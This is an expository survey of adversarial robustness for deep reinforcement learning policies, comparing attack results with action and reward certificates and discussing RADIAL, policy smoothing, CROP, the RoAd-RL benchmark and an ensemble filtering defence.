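Researchers use the word "robust" for three different claims about a policy. An attack result means that the attempted attacks failed. An action certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the action at a given observation. A reward certificate proves that no adversary within the budget can push the expected total reward below a stated value.

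An attack result requires the returns under named attacks, with their budgets and settings. The worst-case return is at most the lowest of these, but it can be far lower, as PA-AD showed for policies that had withstood MAD. An action certificate requires an upper bound on how much the scores can change, which gives a lower bound on the robust radius. A reward certificate requires a bound on the whole run, because it must also cover the consequences of a changed action. In a deterministic run, certifying every action also guarantees the reward.

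A measured perturbation ratio can disprove a claim of low sensitivity, but it cannot provide either certificate. In the invented pendulum report, the search found a largest ratio of 9.4, and the certified upper bound was 31. With a budget of 0.1, the upper bound proves that an attacker cannot change the torque by more than 3.1 newton metres, out of a full range of 4. The measured ratio would suggest a limit of 0.94 newton metres, but the search may have missed a larger change.

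### RADIAL and the overlap between actions

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (RADIAL) trains policies using the kind of bounds an action certificate needs. It computes a range for every unit in the network, starting from the inputs. Suppose the inputs are x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The sum 2x − 3y is 0.4 without an attack and can move by up to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.9. After a ReLU unit, the range is 0 to 0.9. The next layer starts from these ranges, and the last layer gives a lower and an upper limit for each action's score.

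This takes little computation, but it ignores how the values of different units depend on each other. If two scores both equal x, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but treating their ranges separately allows a difference of up to 0.2. The resulting bounds are valid but often loose, especially for networks trained without them.

For a DQN, RADIAL penalises overlap between the chosen action a and each rival y. Let D be the amount by which a's score exceeds y's without an attack. The penalty for that rival is

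D × max(0, upper limit of y − lower limit of a + D/2).

Suppose action a scores 5.0, one rival scores 4.0 and another 4.9, and each score can move by 0.4. The ranges of a and the weaker rival do not overlap, but the gap of 0.2 is smaller than the required D/2 of 0.5, so the penalty is 1 × (4.4 − 4.6 + 0.5) = 0.3. The closer rival's range overlaps heavily with a's, but its penalty is only 0.1 × (5.3 − 4.6 + 0.05) = 0.075, because choosing it would lower the score by only 0.1.

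Raising the required gap from D/2 to 3D/4 cut the RoadRunner policy's clean return from 44,495 to 4,870. The return stayed at 4,870 under attacks of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. The researchers think training had collapsed to a simple policy.

### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

The same ranges can help estimate the worst-case return. In principle, a computer could follow every sequence of actions that the ranges allow and record the lowest total reward. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game, so RADIAL's designers proposed a shortcut, Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC):

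1. Compute the range of each action's score over the ball around the current observation.
2. List the actions whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. No other action can come out on top.
3. Take the listed action with the lowest score at the true observation, and add its reward to the total.
4. Repeat until the game ends.

The table gives results for a budget of 1/255. The last column is the share of actions that have a certificate.

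| Game and policy | Clean return | Under projected gradient descent | GWC | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, ordinary A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0% |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 89.4% |
| BankHeist, ordinary A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 0.5 | 0% |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,197 | 97.6% |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

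In Pong, the ordinary A3C policy gets a perfect score under attack but the lowest possible GWC. Either the attack was too weak or the ranges were too loose, and we can't tell which from these figures. For the RADIAL policies, the two measurements nearly agree, which is much stronger evidence of how robust they are.

GWC can be too low because loose ranges admit actions that no perturbation could cause. It can also be too high, since the action with the lowest score is not always the most harmful and a greedy choice may miss a larger loss later. The RADIAL paper compared GWC with the exhaustive calculation on the first 80 frames of Freeway, where the agent had to score one point. The results matched at three of five budgets. At the other two, GWC was too high in 3 of 40 games. GWC is therefore a useful estimate, but it does not certify reward.

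The paper also does not call RADIAL a "certified defence", the usual name for such methods, because training provides no certificates for observations outside the training data. Certifying a new observation requires a separate calculation.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar's group found a way to certify total reward without bounding the network at all. In Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the policy sees it. The attacker has one budget B for the whole run:

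√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B.

An attacker may spread its perturbation budget over many steps or save it for one decisive moment, and may adapt each perturbation to the history so far.

The bound is easiest to derive for a single step and a single input. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p when there is noise but no attack, where success could be winning the game or scoring at least 100 points. Success depends on the noise, so the noise values that lead to success have total probability p. An attack shifts the noise by B. The bound comes from finding the set of noise values with probability p whose probability falls the most under that shift.

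At a noise value z, the attacked density divided by the clean density is exp((2Bz − B²)/(2σ²)), which rises with z. The set that loses most therefore consists of the lowest values, everything up to some threshold c. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, c must equal σΦ⁻¹(p) for the set to have probability p. After the shift, the noise stays below c with probability Φ((c − B)/σ), so under any attack

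probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

If p is 0.99, the guaranteed probability is 0.91 for B = σ, 0.63 for B = 2σ and 0.25 for B = 3σ. Adding inputs does not change these probabilities, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of the shift matters.

The proof for image classifiers fails when the agent acts over several steps. The agent's action can reveal something about the noise it drew, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation, so the combined noise and perturbations no longer follow a shifted normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues repaired the proof by working backwards. At the last step where the attacker acts, the remaining budget is already fixed, and in the worst case, using it one step earlier does just as much damage. Repeating this argument moves the entire budget to the first step, where the attacker has no earlier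 actions to learn from. The bound is therefore the same as for one step.

They also constructed a one-step game in which the loss exactly equals the bound, so a better guarantee would need extra assumptions about the task, as with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

For scores other than a win or a loss, the method applies the bound to each possible score threshold and adds up the results. Suppose an agent always scores 0, 100 or 200, reaching at least 100 with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.90. Its average is 189 without an attack. With B = σ, the two probabilities remain at least 0.908 and 0.611, which guarantees an average of about 152.

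### Why certificates for single steps do not add up

Suppose each of 100 actions is certified against perturbations of size up to 0.1. An attacker who perturbs every step by 0.1 changes none of the actions, and these perturbations have a total ℓ2 norm of √(100 × 0.01) = 1. An attacker limited only by that total could instead make a single perturbation of size 1, ten times the size any of the certificates covers.

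Even if the attacker must stay within 0.1 at each step, one missing action certificate can make the later ones inapplicable. If action 40 can change, the agent may reach a state that never occurred in the clean run, and the certificates for actions 41 to 100 would then cover observations it no longer receives. A reward certificate can still hold when some actions change. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is flying away from the player's paddle need not lose the point, and Kumar and colleagues' method does not require every action to stay the same.

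### What smoothing certified

Kumar and colleagues estimated their probabilities from 10,000 games, so each certificate holds with 95 per cent confidence rather than certainty. They tested CartPole, Freeway, a version of Pong that ends after one point, and Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

For CartPole, the top score is 200 and one setting used σ = 0.6. If an agent had a perfect score in all 10,000 games, the allowance for sampling error would reduce the probability of a perfect score to 0.986. The certificate would then guarantee an average score of about 177 for B = 0.6 and 117 for B = 1.2. These are the highest guarantees possible with that method and sample size, since an agent that sometimes fails gets less. B = 0.6 spread evenly over 200 steps allows a perturbation of only 0.042 at each step.

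In CartPole and one-point Pong, the smoothed agent's certified average exceeded the average an ordinary agent achieved under attack at larger budgets. This is strong evidence for the defence, because it compares a guaranteed minimum with the result of one attack. The attack was also well suited to the shared budget, since it acted only when the network's own estimates suggested a large loss and stopped as soon as the action changed.

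The method failed on a full game of Pong. The bound allows for tasks in which one early perturbation ruins all later rewards, but in Pong each point is nearly independent of the previous ones. An attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of points, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

Long sequences of images are difficult for a similar reason. Changing every pixel by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.33 per frame, or 3.3 over 100 frames. Keeping B/σ at 1 would then require noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The budgets in reward certificates for video games are therefore far smaller than those in most attack results.

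Kumar and colleagues also attacked their smoothed agents, averaging each gradient over 128 draws of noise. The agents performed much better under this attack than the certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

### CROP

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) also uses Gaussian noise, but gives the attacker a separate budget ε at every step. It provides action and reward certificates for DQN-style policies.

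For actions, the agent draws many noisy copies of each observation, averages the scores and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging has a useful effect on sensitivity. If the scores lie between V_min and V_max, the averaged scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most

√(2/π) × (V_max − V_min)/σ,

whatever the network's weights. With scores between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1, this limit is about 8. (The steepest possible slope is half of that, so the limit is valid but not tight.) Smoothing therefore provides a certified upper bound on sensitivity even for a network too large for the methods based on weights.

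The margin still matters. If the best two averaged scores are p₁ and p₂ on a scale from 0 to 1, the certified radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

For scores of 0.8 and 0.5 with σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.042. More noise increases the factor σ but tends to bring the scores closer together, so the best amount of noise depends on the game. The agent must estimate the averages from samples, so these certificates also hold only with high confidence.

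One of CROP's reward certificates adds noise with standard deviation σ to all H steps of a run and treats an attack budget of ε per step as a total budget of ε√H. If ε√H equals σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. Wu and colleagues found that Pong policies tolerated a σ of about 0.01 to 0.03. With σ = 0.03 and 100 steps, this guarantee holds only up to ε = 0.003. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is a change of about a hundredth of 1/255 per pixel.

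The other main certificate searches a tree of possible runs. It uses the averaged scores to find every action that a perturbation of size ε could cause at each step, and follows each one. It then reports the lowest total reward among the runs. This works only in a deterministic environment and becomes impractical if many actions can change, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps already give about a million runs. In Pong, it certified a useful reward only for small perturbations and little noise.

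Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods. RADIAL did best in Freeway and a version of SA-DQN did best in Pong. For some policies in Freeway, the certified return equalled the return under projected gradient descent over a wide range of perturbation budgets. The return under attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return and the certified return is a lower bound, so the worst-case return is known when the two are equal. Other policies had the same return under attack but very different certificates.

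Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, object that CROP covers only adversaries that do not adapt. The criticism is fair for the whole-run proof, but the percentile formula also follows from Kumar and colleagues' theorem with B = ε√H, so the formula holds against adaptive adversaries too. The tree already includes every action such an adversary could cause. Mu and colleagues' method finds the lowest average reward by convex optimisation, which gave tighter bounds and extends to attacks on the actions.

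Later work has tried to make smoothed agents more useful. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports larger certified radii for its smoothed DQN agents than CROP's. *CAMP in the Odyssey* notes that certified return still falls quickly towards zero as the perturbation budget grows, and that a smoothed agent earns much less than the same agent without noise. Its training method at best doubled the certified return achieved by earlier methods.

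### RoAd-RL

Most defences are supported only by attack results, and the June 2026 benchmark RoAd-RL is meant to make those results comparable. Mohan and colleagues tested DQN, PPO and SAC policies on LunarLander and a simulated highway, using the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and an attack that changes only the two most influential inputs at a time.

The library's seven defences process each observation before it reaches the policy. They include averaging the last three observations, adding Gaussian noise, rounding each input to 4 bits ("feature squeezing"), clipping outliers and replacing suspicious observations with earlier ones. The metrics include average return, the return in the worst runs and the rate of safety violations.

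The benchmark's main score is the area under the curve of return against budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the area for an unattacked, undefended policy. A score of 1 means no loss.

| Task, policy and attack | No defence | Averaging | Gaussian noise | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, fast gradient sign | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
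| LunarLander, DQN, projected gradient | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander, SAC, projected gradient | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, SAC, projected gradient | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Averaging helped on LunarLander but halved the SAC policy's score in the highway environment, where the attack alone had not lowered it. Mohan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that averaging performs consistently well.

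None of the attacks was adapted to a defence, because the library computes each perturbation from the policy's own gradient before applying the defence. An attacker who knew about the averaging could perturb three successive observations in the same direction. Feature squeezing masks gradients, but an attacker can bypass this the way Weng and colleagues handled masking layers.

The projected gradient attack may also be weaker than it looks. On the LunarLander DQN it did less damage than the single-step method, although it searches the same ball. It takes ten steps of ε/10, so an input reaches the edge of the ball only if all ten go in the same direction. If two go the other way, the input moves only 0.6ε.

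The benchmark computes no certificate for the Gaussian noise defence, which has a standard deviation σ of 0.01. That is too little noise for a useful certificate against even a single perturbation of ℓ2 size B = 0.05, because B/σ is then 5 and the smoothing bound lowers the guaranteed chance of success from 99 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

RoAd-RL lists sensitivity to perturbations among its metrics, but the benchmark results do not include it. This metric would have been useful for the PPO highway policy, which scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and defence. The policy may be very robust, or it may choose almost the same action whatever it observes. Measuring a perturbation ratio on its action scores, alongside the margins, would help distinguish these two explanations.

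### Assessing a defence: the 2025 ensemble

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) report a typical attack result in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*. They trained a DQN to drive in two simulated traffic scenarios and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. Their defence passes each attacked observation through three filters and gives the policy the average of the results. One filter adds random noise, another is an autoencoder (a small network trained to reproduce normal observations), and the third uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the main patterns of variation in normal observations.

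| Condition | Highway reward | Highway collision rate | Merge reward | Merge collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Attack, best single filter (PCA) | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three filters | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

The improvement is large, and the policy needs no retraining. But the result shows only that the filters help against one single-step attack, computed with the gradient of the undefended policy. The paper gives no value for ε, so readers cannot compare the attack with others or judge whether it was realistic. It also does not report how the agent drives with the filters when there is no attack. RoAd-RL later found several defences harmful in that condition.

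An attack adapted to this defence would be easy to build. PCA is linear and the autoencoder is a neural network, so the attacker can compute gradients through both, and can average over the random noise as Kumar and colleagues did. Such an attack would favour perturbations that resemble normal variation in traffic, because the filters let those through. The researchers leave stronger attacks to future work.

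They did not measure sensitivity either. A tester could compare the largest perturbation ratio of the policy alone with that of the filters and policy together, at the same observations and with the same budget. If the two ratios were similar, the filters probably disrupted this particular attack without making the system less sensitive. A much lower ratio for the combined system would be encouraging, but it would not be a certificate. The search would have to compute its gradients through the filters, so it would also produce perturbations adapted to the defence, which the tester could then try in traffic.
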